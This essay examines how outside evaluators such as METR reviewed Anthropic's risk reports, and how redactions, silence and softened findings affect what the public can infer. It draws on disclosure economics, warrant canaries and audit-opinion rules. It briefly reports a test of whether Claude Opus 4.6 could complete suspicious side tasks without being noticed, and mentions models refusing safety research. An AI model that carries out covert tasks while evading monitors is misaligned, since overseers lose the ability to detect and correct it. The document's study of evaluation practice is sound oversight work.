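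Anthropic answered some of METR's objections privately. For example, METR wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models, and it dropped the objection after Anthropic explained. Anthropic also admitted methodological problems in a test of whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, which was slightly reassuring, but the admission made METR a little more suspicious of the company's other experiments.

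METR marked the objections that private information had led it to drop, so readers knew it had once objected. They still couldn't judge whether Anthropic's explanation was good enough, because confidentiality can hide an evaluator's reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing.

Anthropic received METR's draft on 25 February and sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. The first significant issue was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, as the main source of misalignment, although earlier stages of training could also produce it. The second was that Anthropic hadn't given a testable description of the abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR kept its two major objections and advised readers to use the review of the original version.

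Anthropic had a general veto over the reviews but blocked nothing. METR made only one change for confidentiality, rephrasing a minor objection to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 in training and scale. METR could still tell readers that these differences might be large enough to make Opus 4.5's good behaviour weak evidence about Opus 4.6.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR's May 2026 review focused mainly on the employee survey. In another part of its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Claude models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research because it couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, so it took this as reassurance about research in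 those fields too.

Opus 4.6 scored too highly on most of Anthropic's usual tests for the results to rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding.

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of how it had followed up with participants and some results from its internal monitoring of research speed. This material allowed METR to criticise the survey in detail in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

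The biggest problem with the survey was that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%". If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, they would have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", since Anthropic was trying to show that the risk was very low.

The sample was also small. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers believed the model had passed the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time.

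METR also thought the survey's framing might encourage employees to understate the model's abilities. Its title referred to "ASL-4", the higher safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and one table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see".

Five employees nevertheless gave worrying answers at first. Three thought the model was likely to reach the threshold within three months, and two thought it already had. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they meant, but it apparently didn't question the people who had given reassuring answers. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressured anyone strongly, though it received only summaries of the conversations.

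In March, METR wrote that all five changed their answers after these conversations, but additional information it received for the May review showed that one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR it had counted that person as a "no" because they were "clearly answering something different". Anthropic may have been right about what the employee meant, but its statement that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold was inaccurate, and nobody could have discovered this from the published report.

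METR also objected to the argument itself, because Claude might speed up AI research dramatically even if it couldn't fully automate it. For example, AI systems could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people decided what to study. METR thought this could lead to the same dangers that Anthropic was trying to rule out. It also wanted Anthropic to properly justify using AI research as a proxy for fields such as biology.

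METR said it did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported the conclusion that the risk was very low, and that it would likely have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence there. It agreed with the conclusion because of its own evaluations, and because people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field.

Those months of public use came after Anthropic had reached its conclusion, so although Anthropic was probably right about the risk, it had not shown this at the time. This kind of reassurance is also unavailable for a model that a company uses only internally, because outsiders would not see most of its failures.

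METR expected Anthropic to correct its reporting of the survey by fixing the count and making clear that the survey had asked about only "modest" improvements to scaffolding. METR wrote an updated review on that assumption and published it alongside the original. Both reviews include METR's more serious objections, to the survey's design and the main argument, which the expected corrections would not address.

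Anthropic didn't redact anything from METR's review or use its veto. But METR received the supporting evidence on 6 March and published the review on 8 May. By then, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 nor METR's agreement with it applied to that model.

### The factor of two

By August 2026, Anthropic was trying to estimate how much Claude was speeding up its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) announced an updated threshold for the automation of AI research, and the company kept its rating of the risk at "low". But a commentary published the next day, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found "noticeably less conviction" behind the rating,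 because Anthropic's best task-based tests no longer revealed the limits of its models.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed this report's section on misalignment using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their work "relatively lightweight". When METR reviewed the section on automated research, it also had extensive non-public data and had spent weeks interviewing staff.

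METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible, because an early warning should come before the risk becomes high. The disagreement matters because Anthropic had said in its February report that its risk reports would need to be more comprehensive if it became less confident that Claude couldn't automate research.

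METR also found that Anthropic had sounded more certain in public, where it said "not yet by a factor of 2", than in private. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said privately that its estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

The public wording therefore matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to two and how uncertain the company was. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. At that rate, a year of work produces 23.6 months of progress at the old speed, about 11 days short of two years. But "not yet by a factor of 2" would also be true of a company whose research was only 10% faster, so someone trying to judge how close Anthropic was to a dangerous acceleration would want to know which case applied.

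In August, Mowshowitz had written in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he found the report moderately reassuring, assuming Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". The omission METR found was far from the worst thing a company could hide, but it concerned one of the report's most important judgements.

Anthropic could have redacted its private wording and the figures behind the 1.97 from METR's review, but it let METR publish enough for readers to see the discrepancy. This is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't using redactions simply to avoid embarrassment.

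### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On the same day, METR published its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and studied internal data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use.

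METR got more access than it had expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR didn't ask to use the company's unreleased models, and Anthropic didn't offer them. METR therefore mainly examined Anthropic's records and the explanations given by Anthropic's researchers.

METR judged that the pace of improvement had probably doubled from its March 2024 to October 2025 baseline. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that can be graded. METR was very uncertain about it and said it wouldn't have been surprised by a pace 1.3 or 3 times the baseline.

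The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

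Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one sudden jump with Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate, could explain the data from the public models alone. The data on unreleased models, which METR could access, make a lasting acceleration more plausible. METR also knew when each internal model had become available to most employees, so it could put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

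But METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. To explain the difference, it suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or that the company might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Many benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so they were becoming less useful for measuring the best models.

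METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because implementing them took a day or two, and that AI had led people to try many more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

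In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR gave this little weight. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run them, and all ten may fail.

METR's estimate doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's August statement. Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI, whereas METR compared current progress with past progress. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes it 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. If progress has tripled, the same calculation gives 3/1.4, or about 2.1. The calculation is crude because AI and the other factors probably reinforce one another, but it shows that METR's headline figure doesn't settle whether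 AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research.

### What METR could not show

Anthropic had redacted most of METR's best evidence, so METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny's summary of the table identifies four kinds of evidence that METR saw but couldn't describe publicly:

- key intermediate measures, which are presumably figures that Anthropic tracks before a model is finished;
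- estimates of algorithmic progress, or how much less computing power the company needs to reach the same performance;
- details of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration;
- details of forecasts, which according to Mowshowitz's quotation from METR included predictions about a future model.

METR could publish the benchmark trends, some of what Anthropic's staff had told it, its guess about AI's contribution and its conclusion about training compute, but not figures for individual stages of training. Readers can therefore examine the case that benchmark scores are rising faster, but not most of the evidence about why they are or whether the trend will continue.

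The estimates of algorithmic progress might have been especially helpful to a sceptic. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause, so better methods are an obvious alternative, and the estimates could have shown directly how quickly they were improving. The estimates would also have been less vulnerable to benchmark saturation. The details of bottlenecks could have helped readers judge whether the doubled rate was likely to become a tripled one.

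Anthropic said it made the cuts because the information could accelerate other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, added that the details were commercially sensitive. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason fits the list of cuts fairly well. For example, a rival could learn from Anthropic's bottlenecks where to concentrate its own effort.

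METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". The problem is worse because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, but the public can't judge how strong the alternatives were.

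Readers can also learn little from the published range about what the secret evidence contributed. METR's overall judgement ranged from about 1.3 to three times the old rate, while its benchmark analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The secret evidence may have mattered more for deciding what caused the acceleration than for measuring it. Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting that it had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but readers have no good way to judge how strong the secret case is.

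Mowshowitz says that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration before the investigation. If so, METR was not simply confirming what it already believed, which is some indirect reason to trust its judgement. But this is only evidence about METR's honesty, and it doesn't help anyone find an error in the analysis.

METR disclosed two other facts that bear on its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic before or during the work, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also said that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which may have influenced how mildly it described the loss of its best evidence.

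METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic ended this part of the investigation before METR had reached a conclusion. The public therefore has only Anthropic's word on a question the company's critics want settled, although the decision isn't evidence that the answer was embarrassing.

METR could therefore publish conclusions that Anthropic had reason to dislike, including the suggestion that Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold the company hadn't declared. Critics of METR had much less evidence to work from. Mowshowitz supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let someone else examine the full evidence.

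### Anthropic's statement of 10 November

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under its policy, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects enough acceleration. Anthropic said it based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

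The statement came five days after METR's publications, but the timing doesn't show that METR caused it. Anthropic already had the underlying data and was about to sell shares to investors who would want to know about such a decision.

Anthropic also didn't concede METR's point that the July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, and relied instead on expectations about later models. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already gone further than the formal review in a personal article, which Mowshowitz quotes. She wrote that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, it looked as though the threshold "has already been crossed". By 10 November, then, Cotra and Anthropic agreed that the company was past the threshold. To judge whether it had crossed the threshold by July, an outsider would need some of the measurements that Anthropic had removed from METR's assessment.

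## What silence and endorsement tell the public

Outsiders who can't see the evidence behind an evaluation can still learn something from whether the evaluator spoke and how favourably. An NDA makes this harder. If no report appears, the developer may have blocked unfavourable results, the results may have been too dull to publish, or nobody may have run a test. A favourable report may be the evaluator's honest view or a milder version of a worse one. Economists worked out much of the theory of how to interpret such signals around 1980, mainly by studying sellers who know more than their buyers.

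### When silence means bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller can be as vague as he likes but can't lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because with three apples he could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", they should conclude that it holds exactly six. He therefore does best to state the exact number, even when it is low.

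Economists call this result unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent ones average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by revealing theirs, and once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45. This repeats until only those at the very bottom have nothing to gain.

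In unravelling, developers whose models pass an outside test publish the results, and readers assume the worst about the rest. If this worked for AI, the public would hardly need evaluators to have a right to publish adverse findings.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has many pieces of data and can hide any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable. If the buyer has time for only a few pieces of data, the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown.

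A system card also has room for only some of a developer's results. A reader who followed Milgrom's rule would assume that the omitted tests went no better than the least flattering one included. This would be unfair to a developer that chose its results for relevance, but most readers can't tell which developers do that.

### Why unravelling often fails

Grossman's argument holds only if buyers can check the seller's statement for free, making the statement costs nothing, and buyers know the seller has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. One of Dye's answers was that investors don't know whether a manager has any news, so a manager who hides bad news looks the same to them as one who has no news.

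Smith's version of Dye's model shows how much this matters. Suppose a fraction p of the students have no transcript and can't prove it. Students whose average is below some cutoff T stay silent, and a student exactly at the cutoff gains nothing either way, so T must equal the average that an employer would expect from a silent student:

T = [p·μ + (1 − p)·F(T)·m(T)] / [p + (1 − p)·F(T)]

Here μ is the average grade of all students, F(T) is the share of students below the cutoff, and m(T) is the average grade of those below it. If one student in five has no transcript, the cutoff is about 2.62. Almost a third of the students with transcripts hide them, and employers treat them all as 2.62 students, although some have a 2.0. If half the students have no transcript, the cutoff rises to about 2.83.

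The public rarely knows whether an outside group tested a particular AI model, so a developer that withholds a bad result can look like one whose model was never tested.

Silence can also have an innocent explanation if disclosure means losing something. In another model that Smith covers, a firm stays silent unless its news is good enough to outweigh what it would lose by revealing it. If revealing a transcript set a student back the equivalent of 0.3 grade points, everyone below 2.6 would keep quiet, even if employers knew that all students had transcripts. For a developer, the loss might be a trade secret that a competitor could infer from a detailed evaluation, and a mildly favourable report might not be worth that.

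A certifier can have its own reasons to reveal little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a certifier with no competitors may do best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard. Sellers still pay for the certificate because buyers would think badly of a product without one. The paper also showed that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

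*Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) models sellers who don't know their product's quality until they pay for a test. The certifier makes the most money by setting a fee at which only some sellers buy the test. Buyers can't see who bought it, so a seller who gets a bad result can hide it and pass for untested. This option makes the test more valuable to sellers, so the certifier can charge more for the test. Dye assumed that buyers wouldn't know who had information, whereas here the certifier profits from keeping them uncertain.

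A developer likewise has reason to pay more, or give more access, for an evaluation it can suppress. This is an obvious concern with paid evaluators, but the silent exit in METR's pilot gave companies a similar option without a fee.

Certifiers can sometimes inform the public better by revealing less. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) contrasts certifiers that publish exact scores with certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, which pass or fail products and typically keep the exact results confidential. Exact scores may put off sellers who expect to do badly, so even a certifier that cares only about informing the public can do better with broad grades that more sellers will accept. Asseyer and Weksler point to Energy Star, a broad label for energy efficiency that covers 96% of the US dishwasher market. Credit ratings are much more precise, and only about half of US municipal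 bonds have one.

This is probably the best defence of METR's decision not to invite comparisons between the four companies in its pilot. But it holds only if the companies that join also stay, and the pilot let them leave silently.

### An experiment on how people interpret silence

Even when unravelling should work, readers may not be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a two-player laboratory game. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

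According to the theory, senders should report every number except perhaps 1, so a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1. In the experiment, senders reported favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

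The senders were therefore behaving sensibly. A sender with a 2 gains by hiding it if receivers guess 2.5 when they hear nothing, but would gain by reporting it if they guessed 1. When receivers are lenient about silence, people with mediocre news have a reason to stay silent, as well as people with terrible news.

The finding about feedback is the most worrying one for AI evaluation. Players who repeatedly learn the true number can see that undisclosed numbers tend to be low, but someone who isn't suspicious of a missing evaluation will probably never find out what it contained. Regulators and specialist journalists may be warier than volunteers playing an unfamiliar game, so the experiment doesn't show how large this error is among the people who follow AI most closely.

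### Suppression and softening

A numerical example shows how much a sceptical reader should infer. Suppose 20% of unreleased models have a serious problem, and the biosecurity group's test flags 80% of the models with the problem and 10% of the safe ones. If the group tests 1,000 models, 200 have the problem and 800 are safe. The test produces 240 adverse findings, of which 160 are correct, and 760 favourable findings, of which 40 are wrong.

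If the group published everything, an adverse finding would raise the public's estimate of the chance of a serious problem from 20% to 67%, and a favourable one would lower it to about 5%.

Now suppose that developers block most of the bad news, so that the public sees 30% of adverse findings and 90% of favourable ones. A reader knows that the group tested a certain model but sees no report. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

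P(problem | silence) = P(silence | problem) × P(problem) / P(silence)

If a model has the problem, silence follows when the test flags it and the developer blocks the finding (0.8 × 0.7), or when the test misses it and the group doesn't publish (0.2 × 0.1), for a total probability of 0.58. Silence follows 24.4% of all tests, so the probability that a model has the problem, given silence, is 0.58 × 0.2 / 0.244, or about 48%. This is more than twice the 20% probability before the test.

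But perhaps the group is busy and publishes only 20% of its favourable findings. Developers still block as many adverse findings as before, but hundreds of favourable ones now go unpublished too, so silence leaves the chance of a problem at about 19%, almost where it started. How much the public can infer from silence depends on the difference between the publication rates for favourable and adverse findings. If the rates were equal, silence would be worthless as evidence, however much the group published.

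A model with a published endorsement has about a 5% chance of a serious problem whether the public sees 90% or 20% of the favourable findings, so blocking reports doesn't make the remaining endorsements less reliable.

Endorsements become less reliable when the evaluator softens bad news. Suppose the public sees 90% of favourable findings, and 30% of adverse findings are also published as endorsements because the evaluator chose gentler wording or gave in to the developer's comments. Of the 756 endorsements there are now, 84 are for models with a serious problem. An endorsement therefore lowers the chance of a serious problem only to about 11%, and a reader who assumes the evaluator softened nothing underestimates the risk by half.

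| What happens to the findings | What the reader sees | Chance of a serious problem |
|---|---|---|
| The public sees 30% of adverse and 90% of favourable findings | Silence after a known test | 48% |
| The public sees 30% of adverse and 20% of favourable findings | Silence after a known test | 19% |
| Developers block reports, but nobody softens them | An endorsement | 5% |
| 30% of adverse findings come out as endorsements, alongside 90% of favourable ones | An endorsement | 11% |

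When reports can be suppressed, the public cannot take an evaluator's silence as a sign that it found no problems. A favourable report can also mislead if the evaluator softened its findings. Removing a developer's right to approve publication makes suppression harder, but an evaluator that fears losing access can still soften its report without any pressure from the developer. A favourable report written without a developer veto might therefore be less reliable than one from an evaluator that is subject to a veto but refuses to soften its findings.

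The example treats all adverse findings alike, which favors developers. If a developer allowed mild criticism and blocked only the most serious findings, silence would be more alarming than the 48% figure suggests, and the published criticism would make the arrangement look better than it was. Anthropic let METR publish harsh reviews of its risk reports, but METR agreed in each case that the risk was low, so the reviews are weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a finding that the risk was high.

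The rates in the example are invented, and outsiders don't know the real ones. METR's published agreements with developers are consistent with both honest endorsement and a fair amount of softening.

### Secret tests and silent exits

Silence raises the chance of a serious problem to 48% only if readers know the model was tested. Suppose the group tests one model in ten and never says which. Most models without a report are then untested, and the chance that one of them has a serious problem is 20.7%, barely above the original 20%. If the group tests half of all models, the figure is about 25%. Developers still block the same share of adverse findings, but readers have little reason to suspect any particular model.

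Under its confidentiality rules, METR gives each non-public model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff say "playful-panda lab" instead of the developer's name, even when everyone in the conversation knows which developer it is. METR also warns staff about forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge, because a well-informed bet can reveal a secret. These rules protect developers' launch plans, which is reasonable before a launch. They are harder to justify once a model is public, because disclosing that METR tested it no longer reveals much.

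The silent exit in METR's pilot has a similar effect. Readers can't reasonably hold a company's absence from the *Frontier Risk Report* against it, since METR may never have invited it. If METR had announced at the start which companies were taking part, readers would have noticed a later absence and had grounds for something like the 48% inference. For the same reason, a nervous company might have refused to take part on those terms.

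A company's silent exit can also distort the report's picture of the industry. The company with the worst private assessment has the most reason to leave, so the companies that stay may be safer than average. METR's findings about the four participants would still be accurate, but they would be a poor guide to developers in general. METR's overall conclusion was already worrying, and if a fifth company did drop out, the report most likely understated the danger.

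### What a redaction statement adds

Milgrom's result also requires a demanding assumption, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A reader of a redacted report can't verify this, but an evaluator can partly do so for the reader because it knows what the developer cut.

Suppose a contract always lets the evaluator say that no redaction affected its conclusions, provided this is true. The statement reveals no secrets and makes the report more credible, so an honest evaluator will include it whenever it can. If it is missing, readers can infer that the developer removed something that affected the conclusions. Unravelling then works for the redactions, even though it failed for the underlying evidence. But readers have to know that the contract allowed the statement. Otherwise, they can't rule out that the evaluator omitted it because the contract prohibited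 it.

METR published a statement of this kind at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report*. It said that, apart from cuts noted in the text, no participating company had removed anything "important to our conclusions". METR calls a statement that discloses an important cut "qualified".

How much the public can infer from an unqualified statement depends on what the evaluator considers important enough to mention. Some cuts that METR did not mention removed support for claims the companies would have disliked, which probably made the case against the companies look weaker. The details may have been too minor to mention individually but significant together. An evaluator can therefore issue an unqualified statement even when cuts have somewhat softened the criticism.

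Redaction statements also don't cover what evaluators leave out by choice. If METR had published only its redaction statement, the statement would have been true, but readers would have known nothing about the unflattering claims METR had left out.

A list of what the developer cut is more useful than a general assurance. When Sato listed the three kinds of material missing from METR's GPT-5 report, readers could decide whether longer extracts from the model's reasoning might have changed their minds. METR's November 2026 table of what it could and could not discuss about Anthropic did something similar on a larger scale. Readers of such a list still don't know whether the missing evidence would reassure or worry them, so they should become less certain rather than more alarmed.

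### The comparison with warrant canaries

Internet companies have tried to make their silence informative in a similar way. American authorities can demand customer data and forbid the company to mention the demand. Some companies therefore regularly publish a statement that they have never received such a demand. If one arrives, the company takes the statement down, and readers can guess why. These statements are called "warrant canaries", after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas. Just Security quotes a definition of the term from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

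Cloudflare, which provides security and other services to websites, has had six such statements on its site since 2019, including one about handing over its encryption keys, according to *Warrant canaries, security theater, and you*. The online forum Reddit's canary disappeared in 2016, according to the security blog post *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died* (2016).

Canaries depend on a legal argument that courts have hardly tested. The government may be able to make a company keep a secret, but forcing it to leave a false statement online would mean forcing it to lie. When EFF published *What is a warrant canary?*, it knew of no court that had upheld either compelled false speech or a canary. The law journal article *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* concludes that a First Amendment challenge could limit some otherwise valid gag orders if they required a false canary. Twitter sued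 in 2014 for the right to say truthfully that it had not received particular kinds of surveillance request. It lost on appeal in 2023, but the ruling didn't settle whether the government can compel a lie.

An evaluator's redaction statement has a firmer legal basis if the developer has agreed to it in the contract, as in METR's case. Without such a clause, the evaluator would be in a weaker position than an internet company, because the argument against compelled lies applies to the government, not to a private NDA. A developer could argue that the evaluator revealed confidential information by dropping its usual statement, and could sue for damages without asking a court to make anyone lie.

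Readers can notice when a canary goes missing because the company publishes it even when it has nothing else to report. A redaction statement, by contrast, appears only as part of a report, so if the developer blocks the whole report, readers don't see the statement either. Redaction statements can therefore help readers judge the cuts in a published report, but not the silences in the example above.

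An evaluator could get closer to a real warrant canary by announcing every quarter that no developer had blocked any of its reports. This would work best for an evaluator with many clients. If it had only one, dropping the announcement would identify the developer and strengthen the developer's claim for breach of contract. If it had twenty, readers would learn that a developer had blocked a report, but not which model the report covered.

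A company with a canary keeps denying that it has received a demand so that people will notice when it stops. Under METR's policy on access, by contrast, staff avoid such denials even when they would be true. This protects secrets well because it makes METR's silence uninformative.

Even a well-designed canary can fail to inform the public. EFF warned that people who aren't watching a canary may never know that it has changed, and that the meaning of a change isn't always obvious. It joined other organisations in a project called Canary Watch to track canaries. A missing or reworded redaction statement would be just as easy to overlook, especially if each evaluator used its own wording and readers had no earlier version to compare it with.

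## The opinions a financial auditor can give, and the rules behind them

The auditor of a listed company must give a written opinion on the company's accounts every year, and the company has to publish it. The auditor can therefore criticise its client publicly, even though the client pays it and it normally has to keep the client's information confidential. Unlike AI evaluators, financial auditors use almost the same sentences for every company, so readers notice when the wording changes.

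In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for these audits. Many other countries use the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which are similar.

### One company, every kind of opinion

Larkfield Scanners is a fictional American company that sells machines to hospitals. For 2027 it reports sales of $200 million and a profit of $20 million.

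The PCAOB's *AS 3101* allows the auditor to give an unqualified opinion if it followed the PCAOB's standards and concludes that the accounts as a whole "are presented fairly, in all material respects". An error is material if a reasonable person would probably consider it important. SEC staff warn auditors not to judge materiality by a percentage alone. An error of $600,000 is only 3% of Larkfield's profit, but it could well be material if correcting it showed that Larkfield had broken the terms of a bank loan.

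Now suppose Larkfield values some ageing scanners at $10 million when it could sell them for only $6 million. It has overstated its profit by $4 million, a fifth of the reported figure. The error is material but concerns only one group of assets, so the auditor would give a qualified opinion, which states that the accounts are fair "except for" the effects of the error. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, the auditor should give all its substantive reasons for the qualification and, if practicable, the main effects on the figures. The auditor can also qualify its opinion because evidence is missing, for example if it can't get audited accounts for a foreign company in which Larkfield owns a stake.

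If Larkfield had instead recorded $60 million of sales that never happened, its figures for sales, profit and money owed by customers would all be wrong. The auditor would give an adverse opinion, which states that the accounts as a whole are not presented fairly. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* distinguishes qualified from adverse opinions more explicitly. The auditor gives a qualified opinion if the misstatement is material but not "pervasive", and an adverse opinion if it is both. A misstatement is pervasive if its effects spread beyond particular items, involve a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures that are fundamental to understanding the accounts.

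In a disclaimer of opinion, the auditor states that it couldn't do enough work to form an opinion. Larkfield's auditor might do this if the company had never counted its stock and its records gave the auditor no other way to check it. An auditor that believes the accounts are materially wrong may not use a disclaimer to avoid saying so.

The auditor should ordinarily also disclaim an opinion if the client significantly limits its work, for example by refusing to let it count inventory. Under the IAASB's rules, the auditor first asks managers to lift the restriction, then takes the matter to the board and looks for other evidence. If the auditor still lacks evidence and any undetected errors could be pervasive, it must withdraw from the audit if that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

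A going-concern statement is different because the accounts may be accurate. Suppose Larkfield has $5 million in cash and must repay a $50 million loan in September 2028, and its bank hasn't agreed to an extension. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2415*, the auditor considers whether there is "substantial doubt" that the company can stay in business for up to a year after the date of the accounts. It judges whether management's plans, such as selling a factory, are likely to work. If the doubt remains, the auditor says so in a paragraph immediately after its opinion. The opinion can still be unqualified if Larkfield has properly disclosed the problem. Otherwise, the auditor may have to give a qualified or adverse opinion.

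The IAASB's equivalent test is whether a "material uncertainty" may cast significant doubt on the company's ability to continue operating. The IAASB (2025) extended the period that auditors must consider to at least twelve months from the date the company approves its accounts. If Larkfield approved its 2027 accounts in March 2028 and its loan were due in February 2029, an auditor would have to consider the loan under the new international rule but not under the American one, which covers only the period to 31 December 2028. The international change applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so most of the first reports under it will appear in early 2028.

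The IAASB also changed what auditors write when they find no such uncertainty. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* (2025) reproduces the new international rules, which require the auditor to state that it has not identified a material uncertainty and that this does not guarantee the company's survival. Readers will therefore no longer have to infer the auditor's conclusion from an omission. In the United States, an auditor with no substantial doubt can leave the subject out of its report, and the PCAOB warns readers not to take comfort from the omission. The PCAOB has a project to consider how to revise its standard.

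### What forces the auditor to give an opinion

American securities law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited by a firm registered with the PCAOB. The auditor's report must contain either an opinion on the accounts as a whole or a statement that the auditor can't give one. An auditor with doubts therefore can't just describe its tests and leave readers to draw their own conclusions.

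The auditor also has little freedom to soften its wording. A qualified opinion should include the word "except" or "exception", because the PCAOB considers phrases such as "subject to" not clear or forceful enough. In a going-concern paragraph, the auditor must use the terms "substantial doubt" and "going concern" and can't make the doubt conditional. Larkfield's auditor couldn't write that there would be substantial doubt unless the bank extended the loan, and would have to decide whether substantial doubt already existed.

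Auditors who give an adverse opinion or a disclaimer may not add that parts of the accounts are fine, since this could distract readers from the main message. For the same reason, auditors who disclaim an opinion because they couldn't do enough work should not list the procedures they did perform. AI evaluators, however, often report at length on tests that couldn't establish whether a model was safe. Other researchers need those details, but a developer can also quote the reassuring ones.

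Larkfield's managers prepare the accounts, but the auditor writes the opinion. Under the IAASB's rules, the auditor tells the board in advance about any qualification it expects to make and the planned wording. The board can argue or produce new evidence, much as developers could when METR sent them courtesy drafts, but it has no right to approve the text. If Larkfield omits information that accounting rules require, the auditor should give a qualified or adverse opinion and, where practicable, should normally publish the missing information itself. By contrast, an AI developer with a redaction right can remove information from the evaluator's report.

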